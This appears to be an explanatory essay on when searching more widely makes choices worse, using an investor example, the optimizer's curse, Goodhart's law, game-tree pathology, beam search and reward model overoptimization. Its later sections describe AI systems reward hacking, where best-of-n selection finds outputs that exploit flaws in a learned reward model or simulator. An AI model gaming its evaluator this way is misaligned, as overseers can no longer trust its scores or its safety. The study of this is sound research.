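# Limiting the search or improving the evaluator: how a bounded reasoner can guard against adversarial options

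## The choice between searching less and judging better

A bounded reasoner is anyone or anything that has to choose with limited time, information and judgement. Textbook decision theory usually starts from a list of options with a value attached to each, but a bounded reasoner has to find its options and estimate how good each one is. These two tasks interact, because a search that turns up more options also creates more chances for a wrong estimate, and the reasoner acts on whichever option it rates highest.

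Suppose an investor has $100,000 to put into one new business and can read either 10 proposals or 1,000. The best of the 1,000 is very likely better than the best of the 10, but the most misleading of the 1,000 is also more misleading than any of the 10. Its story fits what she happens to find convincing, and its weaknesses lie where she doesn't look. It need not be fraudulent, because an honest founder could misjudge his costs in the same way she would.

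Suppose, for example, that one proposal in 200 is excellent and one in 500 is a trap, meaning a ruinous business that she would rate above an excellent one. If the proposals arrive independently, the chance that a pile of n contains at least one proposal of a given kind is 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the frequency of that kind. A pile of 10 then has about a 5% chance of containing an excellent proposal and a 2% chance of containing a trap. For a pile of 1,000, the chances are about 99% and 86%.

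### Generator, evaluator and error

An option, or plan, is anything the agent could choose to do. The generator is the process that brings options to the agent's attention. The investor learns of options through her post and contacts, while someone deciding how to spend a Saturday relies mostly on memory and habit. Breadth, written n, is the number of options the agent considers before choosing.

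The evaluator is whatever the agent uses to judge options before acting. It may be a gut feeling, a spreadsheet, a statistical model or a trusted friend, and is often a mixture. An option's score is the value the evaluator gives it. Its true value is how good it is by the standard the evaluator is meant to track. For the investor, that standard is profit. The standard is much less clear for a career or moral choice, which makes it harder to say what would count as improving the evaluator.

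An option's score is its true value plus an error, so a high score can come from a high true value or a large positive error. The investor can be wrong about what will happen (the factory opens two years late) or about how much she will care (she hates having her savings locked away). Both kinds of mistake affect the same score, so she can't tell from the score alone how much of it is error.

An adversarial option is one that scores far above its true value because it exploits a flaw in the evaluator. Sometimes a person designs it to do so, as a salesman might after studying his customer, but often nobody does. If the investor overrates founders who remind her of herself, then among enough founders she will find one who reminds her of herself very strongly.

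The simplest way to search is best-of-n, which draws n options from the generator, scores them all and takes the one with the highest score. This is a blind search because the scores don't affect which options are generated, whereas in a targeted search they do. An investor runs a targeted search when she tells a founder which parts of his pitch she didn't like and invites him to come back with a new version. So does anyone who asks what would make a half-formed plan feel better and then changes the plan accordingly.

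Targeted search can reach high scores with far fewer options than blind search. Suppose a pitch has ten features, each present or absent, and each adds to or subtracts from the investor's score independently of the others. If she sees pitches drawn at random, with all 1,024 combinations equally likely, she will see about 1,024 on average before meeting the one she likes best. A founder who changes one feature at a time and keeps whichever version the investor prefers will reach that pitch after at most ten changes, whether or not the features have anything to do with profit. Breadth is therefore a fair measure of how hard a blind search presses on the evaluator, but it understates the pressure from a targeted one.

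A small n isn't safe in itself either, because the protection the investor gets from reading few proposals depends on where they come from. Three proposals from a swindler are worse than 300 from a reputable business school.

### Why a perfect judge could search everything

If the investor's error were zero for every possible proposal, best-of-n would select the most profitable proposal in the pile, and adding to the pile could only help. Her only reason to stop reading would be the time it takes. If someone with the same perfect judgement offered to read for her for free, she should have them read every proposal in the world.

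Someone reading through proposals to choose one has two reasons to stop early. Reading takes time and money, and if her judgement is fallible, each further proposal may be the one that fools her. The two reasons are easy to confuse because both favour reading less, but reading faster or hiring a cheaper assistant removes only the first. If the assistant shares her blind spots, the second problem gets worse, because she can now read far enough to reach the proposals that fool them both.

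People can't tell very well by introspection whether they limit their search to save time or to avoid being fooled. Most people consider only a handful of plans for most decisions, and would probably say they had no time for more. It is harder to say whether anyone regularly declines to consider a plan for fear of being fooled by it. People do avoid certain salesmen, or decide not to think about a tempting offer late at night, seemingly for that reason.

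### Two responses

The choice between the two remedies came up in 2022 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, had published an essay there on how to motivate AI systems. He described an ordinary person who thinks of a few plans, grades them by gut feeling and picks the best. Turner argued that this person grades plans without aiming for a high grade.

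A commenter replied by describing his own planning. The more plans he considered, and the more widely he searched, the more likely he was to find an unusually good and unconventional one. He was also more likely to hit on something like an adversarial input and "end up doing something really bad". One response he saw was to optimise the search process, using intuition or calculation to decide how many plans to consider and where to search for the best trade-off between the two outcomes. The other was to improve his evaluation process so that he could search more widely without excessive risk.

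The first response concerns where to search as well as how much, and for someone who has been too timid it could mean searching more. As for the second, the commenter wanted better judgement so that he could search more widely, which is a narrower aim than accuracy for its own sake. An investor who learns to tell mediocre businesses from slightly better ones has improved her accuracy, but she can safely search almost no more widely than before, since mediocre businesses were never going to ruin her.

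The commenter put "adversarial input" in quotation marks because he wasn't sure what he or Turner meant by it. When pressed, he gave everyday reasons for believing such inputs exist. He had done things he later regretted, having rated them highly in ways he no longer endorsed. He had seen other people do obviously crazy things, and had seen propaganda talk people, himself included, into bad ideas. If others could persuade him of bad ideas, he reasoned, he could presumably persuade himself of his own. These anecdotes support his modest claim that a human evaluator has flaws large enough for an option to exploit. They don't establish how common such options are among the plans a person would ordinarily think of, and the right breadth of search depends heavily on that.

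Vivek Hebbar, another participant, asked by what standard the evaluator was supposed to improve. Turner held that someone who searches widely still isn't aiming at high scores, and he used this distinction to argue for a different kind of planning.

In principle, the evaluator doesn't have to be perfect. If the search covers every option, every bad option only has to score below the best good one, and errors further down the ranking don't affect the choice. Best-of-n needs more than that, because a sample of n options may not contain the best good one. To guarantee that a bad option never beats a good one in the same sample, the evaluator has to score every bad option below every good one, though it can still misjudge how good or bad each is. A correspondent of Turner's offered a deliberately silly example of a rule that gives a score of 1 to sitting on a chair and chewing gum in one exactly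 specified way, and 0 to every other plan in the universe. An agent can search every plan with that rule and never be fooled. Turner agreed, but replied that the rule works only because its author has already written the answer into it. The purpose of searching is to find good options that one couldn't have specified in advance, and to find them the evaluator has to judge options it has never seen.

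A critic of Turner's added that a flawed evaluator can still be good enough if the search can't find its flaws. That seems right, and it means we have to consider the search and the evaluator together to judge whether the evaluator is adequate or the search is too wide.

### Disappointing, worse and disastrous choices

"The search went wrong" can mean several things, and the investor can calculate each with a few more invented figures. Suppose an ordinary proposal earns her $10,000 and an excellent one $100,000, and she scores both correctly. A trap loses the whole $100,000, but she scores it as a profit of $120,000. As before, one proposal in 200 is excellent, one in 500 is a trap and the rest are ordinary. She takes the proposal with the highest score, so she chooses a trap whenever the pile contains one. The averages below are in thousands of dollars.

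| Proposals read | Chance of choosing an excellent one | Chance of choosing a trap | Average score of her choice | Average true value of her choice | Average true value with a perfect evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | 2% | 16.5 | 12.1 | 14.4 |
| 100 | 32% | 18% | 59.0 | 19.1 | 45.5 |
| 1,000 | 13% | 86% | 117.2 | −73.1 | 99.4 |

A choice is disappointing when it is worth less than its score. At 100 proposals the investor expects $59,000 on average and gets $19,000, so she is disappointed by $40,000. If she cares about average profit, she was still right to read 100 proposals rather than 10, because 10 would have brought her only $12,000. Anyone who picks the highest of several uncertain scores should expect some disappointment, even when the scores are unbiased on average, a tendency known as the optimizer's curse. Her disappointment is therefore evidence that her scores were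 too high, not that she read too many proposals.

A choice is worse when it is worth less than what a narrower search would have found. On average, this happens when she extends her search from 100 proposals to 1,000, and her result falls from a gain of $19,000 to a loss of $73,000. A choice can be worse without being disappointing. Suppose a different investor underrates every business. After a long search, she picks one that she scores at 8 and that turns out to be worth 9, having passed over an earlier one that she scored at 7 and that was worth 20. Her pick is worth more than she expected, but she would have done better to stop early.

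A disastrous choice is one whose true value is so low that the agent can't easily recover from it. This depends on what the agent can bear, not on the choice's score or how it compares with the result of a narrower search. Going from 10 proposals to 100 raises the investor's average profit but also makes her about nine times as likely to lose everything. The better policy may well be 100 proposals if the $100,000 is spare money, but it may be 10 if the money is her pension. So two people with the same generator and evaluator can reasonably choose different search breadths.

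Both responses help in this example. If the investor keeps her judgement as it is and only changes how much she reads, her average profit peaks at roughly $19,000, when she reads about 90 proposals. If she learns to recognise half of the traps, the peak rises to nearly $37,000, at about 200 proposals. Even with this better judgement, she still loses about $27,000 on average if she reads 1,000 proposals. The figures leave out the cost of learning to recognise traps, so they don't show which response she should prefer.

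They also assume she knows things no real investor knows. She would need to know what kind of mistakes she makes, because small, evenly spread errors have very different effects from a few enormous ones. She doesn't know how common traps are, and has to infer from her record whether she already reads more proposals than she can judge reliably. With some idea of that, she can consider how many proposals to read, which parts of her judgement to improve first, and how to split a fixed number of hours between reading more and checking better. She might also consider getting her proposals from somewhere else.

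## Working out how a wider search goes wrong

The investor's traps are only one kind of error. Most of her mistakes are probably smaller and lean neither way. She rates one proposal a little too high and another a little too low. These errors cancel out over the whole pile, but not for the proposal she picks.

### The optimizer's curse

*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes a decision maker who estimates the value of each of n options. Smith and Winkler define an option's true value as the figure she would reach with unlimited time, money and computing power. Her estimates might come from a $50,000 consulting project when the true values would cost millions to find. They assume that the estimates are unbiased, so each would be right on average if she repeated the analysis many times. She then picks the option with the highest estimate, as in best-of-n.

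*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their examples and proves the result with two comparisons. Suppose she picks option A when B is the best. A's score is at least as high as B's, because she picked A, and its true value is no higher than B's, because B is the best. A's error, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as large as B's. B's error is zero on average, because B is the best option regardless of its score, so A's error must be zero or more on average. It averages exactly zero if she always picks the best option.

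In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has an independent error that follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average, so a reasoner who picks the option with the highest estimate expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The average disappointment grows to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

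All the options in this example were worth the same, so she hasn't chosen badly. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on randomised experiments, distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimate and its true value from the loss of failing to pick the best option. The loss depends only on which option she picks, so she can have a large gap and no loss.

When the options differ more, she is less disappointed and more likely to choose correctly. *Correction to “The Optimizer’s Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaces some wrong figures in the original paper for three options with evenly spaced true values. If neighbouring options differ by 1, which is also the standard deviation of the errors, she finds the best one 73% of the time and her disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22 as the original paper stated. If they differ by 2, she finds the best one 92% of the time and her disappointment is 0.21.

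Errors that the options share mislead the investor less. If she overrates every restaurant by the same amount, none gains an advantage over the other restaurants. Smith and Winkler illustrate this with two equally good options, each as likely to get an estimate that is too high as one that is too low by the same amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, in which case she picks an overrated option. If the two errors always match, the estimate for her pick is too high only half the time and is right on average.

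People make this mistake too. Tuck School of Business' *Curb Your Enthusiasm* describes an experiment in which people looked at listings from recent home sales, chose the house they thought had sold for the most and then estimated its price. They overestimated it significantly compared with people who estimated the price of a single house assigned at random. In a later experiment, people's estimates were already too high for the houses they went on to choose. This fits the optimizer's curse better than the idea that people inflate their estimate of a choice after making it.

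### Ordinary noise

Real options differ in value, so a wider search can find better ones. Suppose the true values of the proposals that reach the investor follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Her error follows the same distribution and doesn't depend on the true value. These assumptions, like the others in this model, are illustrative.

Value and error then contribute equally to a high score, so a proposal that scores 4 is worth 2 on average. With 10 proposals, the winner scores 2.18 on average and is worth 1.09. With 100 it scores 3.55 and is worth 1.77, and with 1,000 it scores 4.58 and is worth 2.29. Going from 10 to 1,000 proposals more than doubles her disappointment, but it also more than doubles the value of what she gets, so she should keep reading indefinitely if reading took no time or effort.

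The investor should halve every score before she plans her spending around it. This correction uses her prior knowledge of how much proposals vary, and it makes her forecasts right on average but doesn't change the ranking. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives the general rule for AI systems that test several changes and adopt the one with the best measured result. The winner's true lead over the average option is a fixed share of its measured lead. In the investor's case the share is a half, and it would be smaller if her errors were larger.

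The same paper gives an example in which a single option is enough to mislead. Suppose a change does harm of 1, and the test of it has a normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1. The test makes the change look beneficial about 16% of the time, and in those cases the measurement is too high by about 1.53 on average. Anyone who adopts the change only when it looks beneficial is therefore relying on inflated measurements, even though the error averages zero over all tests. Similarly, an investor who reads one proposal a year and invests only if she likes it has hardly searched at all, but she still acts only on high scores.

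### Rare adversarial options

We now add to this model a small probability p that any given option is adversarial. An adversarial option outscores every ordinary one, but its true value is −L, a loss to the investor. Let g(n) be the average true value of the winner among n ordinary options, which is 1.09 when n is 10.

The chance that none of the n options is adversarial is (1 − p)^n, and in that case she gets g(n) on average. Otherwise the pile contains at least one adversarial option, and she picks it and loses L. Her average result is therefore

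V(n) = (1 − p)^n g(n) − [1 − (1 − p)^n] L.

The table takes p as one in 1,000 and L as 10, which is ten times the standard deviation of the ordinary true values.

| Options considered | Average true value with ordinary noise only, g(n) | Chance that at least one is adversarial | Average true value, V(n) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.0% | 0.98 |
| 26 | 1.40 | 2.6% | 1.11 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 9.5% | 0.65 |
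| 1,000 | 2.29 | 63.2% | −5.48 |

The average result peaks at about 1.11 with 26 or 27 options. It falls to zero by about 175 options, roughly what she would get by picking a proposal at random.

Going from 26 options to 100 adds 0.37 to what she gains when nothing goes wrong, but it also raises the chance of a loss by about seven percentage points. Each point lowers her expected gain by about 0.11, because she loses 10 and also gives up a good option worth 1.4. The extra risk therefore lowers her expected gain by about 0.8 in total. Each new option carries the same one-in-1,000 risk but offers a smaller improvement, because the best option so far is already hard to beat.

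The two kinds of error also call for different improvements in judgement. If the investor halves the standard deviation of her ordinary errors, the peak rises from 1.11 to 1.48, but she reaches it at only 31 options, so the range she can safely search hardly widens. If she instead makes adversarial options ten times rarer, the peak rises to about 1.7, at roughly 200 options.

The assumption that an adversarial option outscores everything matters a lot here. If it always scores exactly 4 instead, some ordinary option in a pile of 1,000 usually scores higher, so she picks an adversarial one in only about 6% of such searches. An adversarial option with a moderately high score can be most dangerous at a middling breadth, before the search has found the good options that would beat it.

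So a single peak isn't inevitable. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four ways in which true value can respond to stronger selection. It can keep rising, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. In the investor's model it falls from the start if an adversarial option costs more than about 400, because then even a second proposal isn't worth the risk. For ordinary best-of-n with language models, *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports the rise and fall seen in the table.

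### Thick-tailed error

Hard selection can also fail without any special class of traps, depending on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Normal errors have a thin tail: an error above 4 standard deviations is about 43 times rarer than one above 3, and one above 5 is about 110 times rarer than one above 4. Other distributions, such as power laws, have thick tails. If the chance of an error exceeding x is 1/x³, for example, an error above 4 is only 2.4 times rarer than one above 3, and an error above 101 is hardly rarer than one above 100.

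A very high score usually requires both a good option and a favourable error when errors are thin-tailed, because an error large enough to produce the score alone would be extremely rare. When errors are thick-tailed, one huge error is often the most likely explanation for such a score, and it is almost as likely to affect a mediocre option as a good one.

Suppose half the options are worth 1 and half are worth 0, and the investor keeps only those that score above some threshold. The table shows what share of the options she keeps are good, under three kinds of error that are independent of true value. The normal error has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential error has an average of 1, and the power-law error is the one just described, starting at x = 1. These figures are illustrative too.

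| Options she keeps | Normal error | Exponential error | Power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Top 1 in 10 | 87% | 73% | 78% |
| Top 1 in 100 | 95% | 73% | 65% |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 97% | 73% | 57% |
| Top 1 in a million | 99.5% | 73% | 51% |

With power-law error, she does best by keeping slightly more than half of the options, and 89% of those she keeps are good. Being more selective than that undoes the gain. Taking the best of n options is roughly as selective as keeping the top one in n, so a reader can also use the table to see the effect of a wider search. The power-law error also has the smallest standard deviation of the three, so she could not detect the problem from the typical size of her mistakes.

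El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove versions of these results for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Goodhart's law is the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call the law weak when further selection on the measure is useless, as with exponential error, and strong when it does harm, as with power-law error. In the strong case, as selection increases, the average true value rises, then falls back to what it would have been with no selection.

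They also give a rough limit for power-law error. If ρ is the correlation between score and true value, keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. By this limit, the smallest safe fraction is about half at a correlation of 0.9 and 14% at 0.99. To keep only the top 1% safely, the investor would need a correlation of about 0.99995, which few real evaluators could come near. The limit isn't universal, though. When true values also have thick tails, the decline can begin much later. In one of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's examples, it began at a selectivity of about one in four million, whereas the rough limit would have been one in 256.

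Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, state more general conditions under which selecting very hard on the score gains nothing. Their theorem assumes that:

- the error is independent of true value, and true value has a finite average;
- the error is subexponential, which means that when the sum of two independent errors is enormous, it is almost always because one of them is enormous. Formally, the chance that the sum exceeds x approaches twice the chance that a single error does;
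- the tail of true value is sufficiently thinner than the tail of the error. For some p greater than 1 (here an exponent, not a probability), t^p times the chance that true value exceeds t, divided by the chance that the error exceeds t, goes to zero as t grows.

Under these conditions, the average true value of the options that score above a threshold approaches the average of all options as the threshold rises. Kwa and colleagues prove an opposite result for errors with a tail thinner than any exponential, such as normal errors. If the error is independent of true value, and true value has a finite average but no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit as the threshold rises.

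The comparison between the two tails matters for the investor because business returns may well have thick tails too. If a few start-ups are worth hundreds of times as much as the rest, a very high score could come from one of them rather than from a huge error. The more likely explanation depends on which tail is thicker, and an investor with a few dozen past investments can hardly know that.

The investor ends up where she would have been had she picked at random, so her long search is wasted. "Catastrophic" is a strong word for these results unless a random pick would also be catastrophic.

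### When the worst options get the largest errors

Independent errors can't make the winner worse on average than a random pick, however thick their tail. If every option draws its error from the same distribution, a better option is at least as likely to win as a worse one. Search can do worse than a random pick only if the errors depend on true value, as they do in V(n), where all the enormous errors belong to adversarial options worth −L.

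Removing independence also weakens the result about thin tails. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator judges every option exactly, except those worth between −1 and 1, for which its error is normal with a standard deviation of 2. All the tails are thin, and the scores are unbiased at every level of true value. Yet as the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options falls to zero. An excellent option gets a very high score only if its true value is equally high, which is much rarer than a mediocre option getting such a score through a large error. An investor who accurately judges excellent and terrible businesses but guesses about the rest would have this problem.

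El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a much worse case. The error again averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but its tail gets thicker as options get worse. Selecting more strictly by score then lowers the average true value without limit. The investor could check that her scores are right on average for good and bad proposals alike, and equally variable for both, and still face ever larger average losses as she selects more strictly.

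Such a pattern could arise when founders pitch to an investor. The founder of a sound business can describe it plainly, but the founder of a hopeless one needs an unusually persuasive proposal. The hopeless proposals that the investor ranks highest will then be the ones that exploit the investor's weak points. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error depends on true value in language models too, because the evaluators they tested appeared to have thin-tailed scores, and thin-tailed errors that were independent of true value wouldn't explain why other researchers had seen results get worse under stronger selection.

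### Steering towards a high score

V(n) assumes blind draws, so the risk is the same for every option the investor reads, but in a targeted search the risk can rise with each step.

Suppose the founder who revises his pitch one feature at a time has 20 possible features, and the pitch is adversarial only if it has all 20. If each is present half the time, about one random pitch in a million is adversarial, so an investor who reads 100 of them has about a one-in-10,000 chance of meeting one. But if each feature makes her like the pitch slightly more, the founder will reach the adversarial pitch after at most 20 changes.

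The founder succeeds because each step towards the flaw raises the score, so he can follow the investor's reactions without knowing where they lead. If the first 19 features had no effect on her and only the complete set impressed her, he would have no reactions to guide him and would do no better than chance. Many human weaknesses seem to be gradual in this way. For example, someone who is pleased by a little flattery will usually be pleased by more of it, up to a point.

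Steering also finds good options faster when the features that raise the score raise true value too. An honest founder who revises his pitch in response to her questions may end up with a better business. But if the search continues after those improvements run out, only changes that exploit her errors can still raise the score.

An experiment by Kwa and colleagues gives some idea of how far steering can move a search. They used a language model as the generator and another model, trained to rate text, as the evaluator. An algorithm then altered short texts over 1,000 rounds to raise their rating. The generator would have produced the highest-rated text with a probability of about one in 10^582, so a blind search would practically never have found it. However, a string of random text fragments of the same length would be about as improbable, and the text's rating was a modest 2.24, against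 an average of 0.33 for the generator's own texts. The experiment shows that steering quickly moves a search beyond the texts that blind draws would find, but the search didn't find a spectacular flaw in the evaluator there.

The investor may also face a targeted search without knowing it. Even if she reads proposals in random order and never comments on them, the founders may have studied which businesses she funded before and steered their proposals accordingly. In the model, if this raised the share of adversarial options to one in 50, V(n) would be negative at every breadth, and she would do better to keep her money.

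### Which case applies

A reader can ask a few questions about a decision to find out which of these models is closest:

- Is the largest mistake she can remember about the same size as the next few, or many times larger? Mistakes of similar size suggest ordinary noise, and then she can search widely as long as she discounts the winner's score. One mistake that dwarfs the rest suggests a thick tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang leave open how best to infer the tail from a sample, and the sample is often biased. The investor, for example, rarely learns how wrong she was about the proposals she turned down.
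- Do bad options have some way of looking better than good ones? If her errors have nothing to do with true value, searching too widely wastes effort but doesn't leave her worse off than chance. If the worst options are also the ones she overrates most, a wider search can do real harm, even when her scores are right on average.
- What would the worst option cost, compared with what a slightly better one would bring? Someone choosing a restaurant can ignore a one-in-1,000 trap, because a bad dinner costs about as much as a good one gains. Someone choosing where to put her pension can't.
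- Did anyone, herself included, use her reactions to shape the options? If so, the number she has considered says little about her risk. She needs to know how many rounds of revision the options have been through, and whether the later rounds improved anything besides her opinion of them.

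## Signs that the search has outrun the evaluator

Researchers have found that searching harder can make choices worse in board games, machine translation, language models and robots. They could measure how good each choice really was, but the investor usually can't do that until long after she has paid. The causes they found suggest some checks she could run on her own judgement.

### Looking further ahead in games

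The oldest results concern the depth of the search, not its breadth. A game-playing program usually can't follow every line of play to the end, so it looks a fixed number of moves ahead, scores the positions it finds there and works backwards by a rule called minimax. The rule assumes the program will always take the move with the highest score and its opponent the one with the lowest. Looking further ahead changes how the program scores its available moves but doesn't give it more moves to choose from.

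Around 1980, Don Beal, Dana Nau and Judea Pearl studied model games in which searching deeper doesn't lead to better moves. Programmers had assumed it would, because it did in chess. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Beal analysed a simple model of minimax and found to his surprise that the scores minimax worked back from deeper positions were slightly less trustworthy than the evaluator's own. Nau's *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980) proved a stronger result. In his games, whenever the choice of move matters, a of the moves are correct and b are mistakes, and the evaluator's errors on different positions are independent. For almost every such evaluator, and all but finitely many values of a and b, as the search deepens without reaching the end of the game, the chance of a correct move approaches a/(a + b), the same as for a player who moves at random. The deeper the program looks, the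 more likely it is to give every move the same score, and then it has to guess.

Pearl invented a game for studying the efficiency of search procedures. Each square of a board holds a 1 or a 0 at random. Two players take turns to cut the board in half and throw one half away, and the last square decides the winner. *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (Nau, 1982) analyses this game with an evaluator that counts the 1s left on the board. The count becomes much more accurate towards the end of the game, so a deeper search applies it where it is more reliable. Looking further ahead tended to help when seven moves or fewer remained, but in longer games it increasingly often led to worse moves, unless the search nearly reached the end.

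Suppose an evaluator misjudges one position in ten, and the program has two moves that both lose. Minimax scores the position as a win if the evaluator misjudges either move, which happens 19% of the time. When both moves win, minimax scores the position as a loss only if the evaluator misjudges both, which happens 1% of the time. In a Pearl game where both players have a reasonable chance, minimax adds more errors in the first way than it removes in the second. If the evaluator's error rate is 10% throughout, a search two moves deep misjudges about 14% of positions, and a search four moves deep about 19%.

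This problem seems not to arise in most real games because neighbouring positions resemble each other. Suppose the four positions two moves ahead are always either all wins or all losses, with each case equally likely. A two-move search with the same evaluator then misjudges only about 3% of positions, because the evaluator must make at least two mistakes for the search to get the answer wrong. Nau also found in a simulation that strong dependence between neighbouring positions could make the problem disappear.

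Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010) later combined the competing explanations in *When is it better not to look ahead?*. According to *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022), they found that deeper search does the most harm when there are many moves per turn, neighbouring positions differ a lot in value and the evaluator can return only a few distinct scores. They also found this harm in parts of real games, including some chess endgames.

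Another explanation is that real games can end early. Abramson (2013), in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax*, ran a program with two evaluators. Deeper search led to worse moves with the evaluator that recognised wins only at the last level of the game, but not with the one that recognised wins at various levels. A position identified with certainty as a win contributes no error, however many steps back the program carries its value.

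Imagining more of a plan's consequences in order to judge it better can add error as well as information, because the planner picks the best of several guesses at each step. Looking further ahead probably helps most when some of the steps lead to outcomes the planner can be sure of.

### Wider beams in machine translation

Neural machine translation systems of the late 2010s built a translation one word at a time, giving each possible next word a probability. A procedure called beam search kept the k most probable partial translations at each step, where k, the beam width, sets the breadth of the search. The evaluator was the probability that the model gave to the whole sentence. This is a targeted search because the system uses the probabilities to choose which partial translations to extend.

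In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) tried a range of beam widths on eight language pairs. As the beam widened, translation quality rose and then fell, and the best width ranged from 4 to about 30, depending on the languages. Beyond that width, the search found translations that the model rated as more probable but that were worse, mainly because they were too short.

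Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, built an exact search, which always finds the translation the model rates highest. On a standard English–German test set, that translation was empty for more than half of the sentences. A beam search of width 10 scored about 30 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, while the exact search scored about 2. The beam search did better because it usually missed the model's highest-rated translation.

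The empty translation scores highest because a sentence's probability is the product of its words' probabilities. A good translation of twenty words, each with a probability of 0.7, has a probability of about 0.0008. If the probability of stopping before the first word is 0.001, the empty translation scores higher than the good one. A narrow beam discards the empty translation at the first step, when several first words are far more probable than stopping. A wide beam keeps it, and by the end of the search the longer translations have lower probabilities.

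The flaw in the evaluator had therefore gone unnoticed because the search was narrow. Someone who judged the evaluator by the translations alone would have thought it sound, and might have paid for a faster computer to search more widely. An investor who has done well from a few proposals a year is in the same position. Her record is evidence that her judgement works on the proposals she has been reading, but it is very little evidence about the ones a longer search would bring.

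Developers have since changed what they search for. Koehn and Knowles found that adjusting the score for length helped, although very wide beams still lowered quality. Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, argued that the most probable translation is the wrong target, and recommended sampling several translations and choosing the one that agrees best with the others. Language models that translate today often sample words from their probabilities instead of searching for the most probable sentence. The empty translation is now mostly of historical interest, although the most probable sentence may be no better than before.

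### The rise and fall with learned evaluators

Developers of language models often use a learned evaluator called a reward model, which scores responses. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and the developer trains the reward model to predict their choices. Under the usual method, the predicted chance that people prefer one response to another depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to every score would not change these predictions, so a single score has no meaning by itself.

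In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens when one searches hard against a learned evaluator. They treated a large reward model's scores as the true values, because asking people to judge every response would have cost too much. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's judgements, then used each smaller model to pick the highest-scoring of n responses (best-of-n), with n as high as 60,000. As n grew, the chosen response's score from the smaller model kept rising, while its true value rose and then fell.

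They described the curve with a short formula. Let d be the square root of ln n − (n − 1)/n. The expression under the root is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. Here it compares the responses that win with the responses that the generator produces unaided. The average gain in true value over an unselected response is then

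R(d) = d(α − βd).

The coefficient α sets how fast true value rises at first, and β sets how quickly the evaluator's flaws reduce the gain. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Both coefficients changed smoothly with evaluator size, and evaluators that were larger or trained on more comparisons gave better results.

The decline is gentle because d grows slowly with n. Suppose, for illustration, that α is four times β, which puts the peak at d = 2.

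| Responses considered | d | Gain as a share of the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 75% |
| 147 | 2 | 100% |
| 22,000 | 3 | 75% |
| 24 million | 4 | 0% |

On this curve, someone who considers a few hundred responses too many loses almost nothing. True value fell much more steeply for the investor, because each of her rare traps cost far more than a good proposal could earn. So even someone who knows that true value will eventually fall has to find out how steeply.

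In the experiment, a smaller evaluator's scores diverge from those of a larger one of the same kind. Human judgement may differ from a reward model in ways the larger model doesn't capture, so a decline in quality as judged by people could start earlier or later.

### A robot with a faulty simulator

A later experiment, reported in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026), used simulated robots. A model that turns camera images and instructions into movements proposed between 1 and 75 short movements at a time. A simulator predicted the result of each, a scoring rule gave equal weight to safety and progress on the task, and the robot carried out the movement with the highest score. The researchers put errors only into the predictions, for instance by adding random noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects. They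 could then score each chosen movement again with the correct physics simulator to get its true value, which they called its clean reward.

When the robot had to place a red apple, increasing the number of candidate movements from 5 to 50 kept raising the predicted reward of the chosen movements, while their clean reward fell. When it had to place a frying pan, going from 5 to 75 candidates raised the predicted reward from 0.119 to 0.196 but lowered the clean reward from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed the frying pan task, however many candidates it considered, but its success rate reached 100% with a perfect simulator as the evaluator.

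These are among the worst results, and Khattar and colleagues chose them after seeing the data. The average over all 60 task cases and all the kinds of simulator error looks better.

| Evaluator and candidates | Safe completion | Episodes with a safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (1 candidate) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Faulty simulator, 75 candidates | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Perfect simulator, 75 candidates | 49.8% | 4.5% |

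The faulty simulator captured about half of the possible gain in safe completion but only about a fifth of the possible gain in safety. An engineer who looked only at these averages would correctly conclude that choosing among 75 candidates beats taking the first one, but would miss the tasks in which choosing among them did harm.

Khattar and colleagues also traced the cause of many of the unsafe choices. They took decisions for which they had saved all 75 candidates, discarded every candidate that the faulty simulator predicted to be unsafe and picked the highest-scoring one left. They picked an actually unsafe movement in 95 decisions when they considered only the first 5 candidates, and in 161 when they considered all 75. The wider search had found more high-scoring movements that broke a safety rule but that the simulator predicted to be safe. No filter based on the simulator's predictions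 can remove these movements. Khattar and colleagues also cite similar trouble in planners that learned their evaluator from human preferences.

### Comparing scores with outcomes at several breadths

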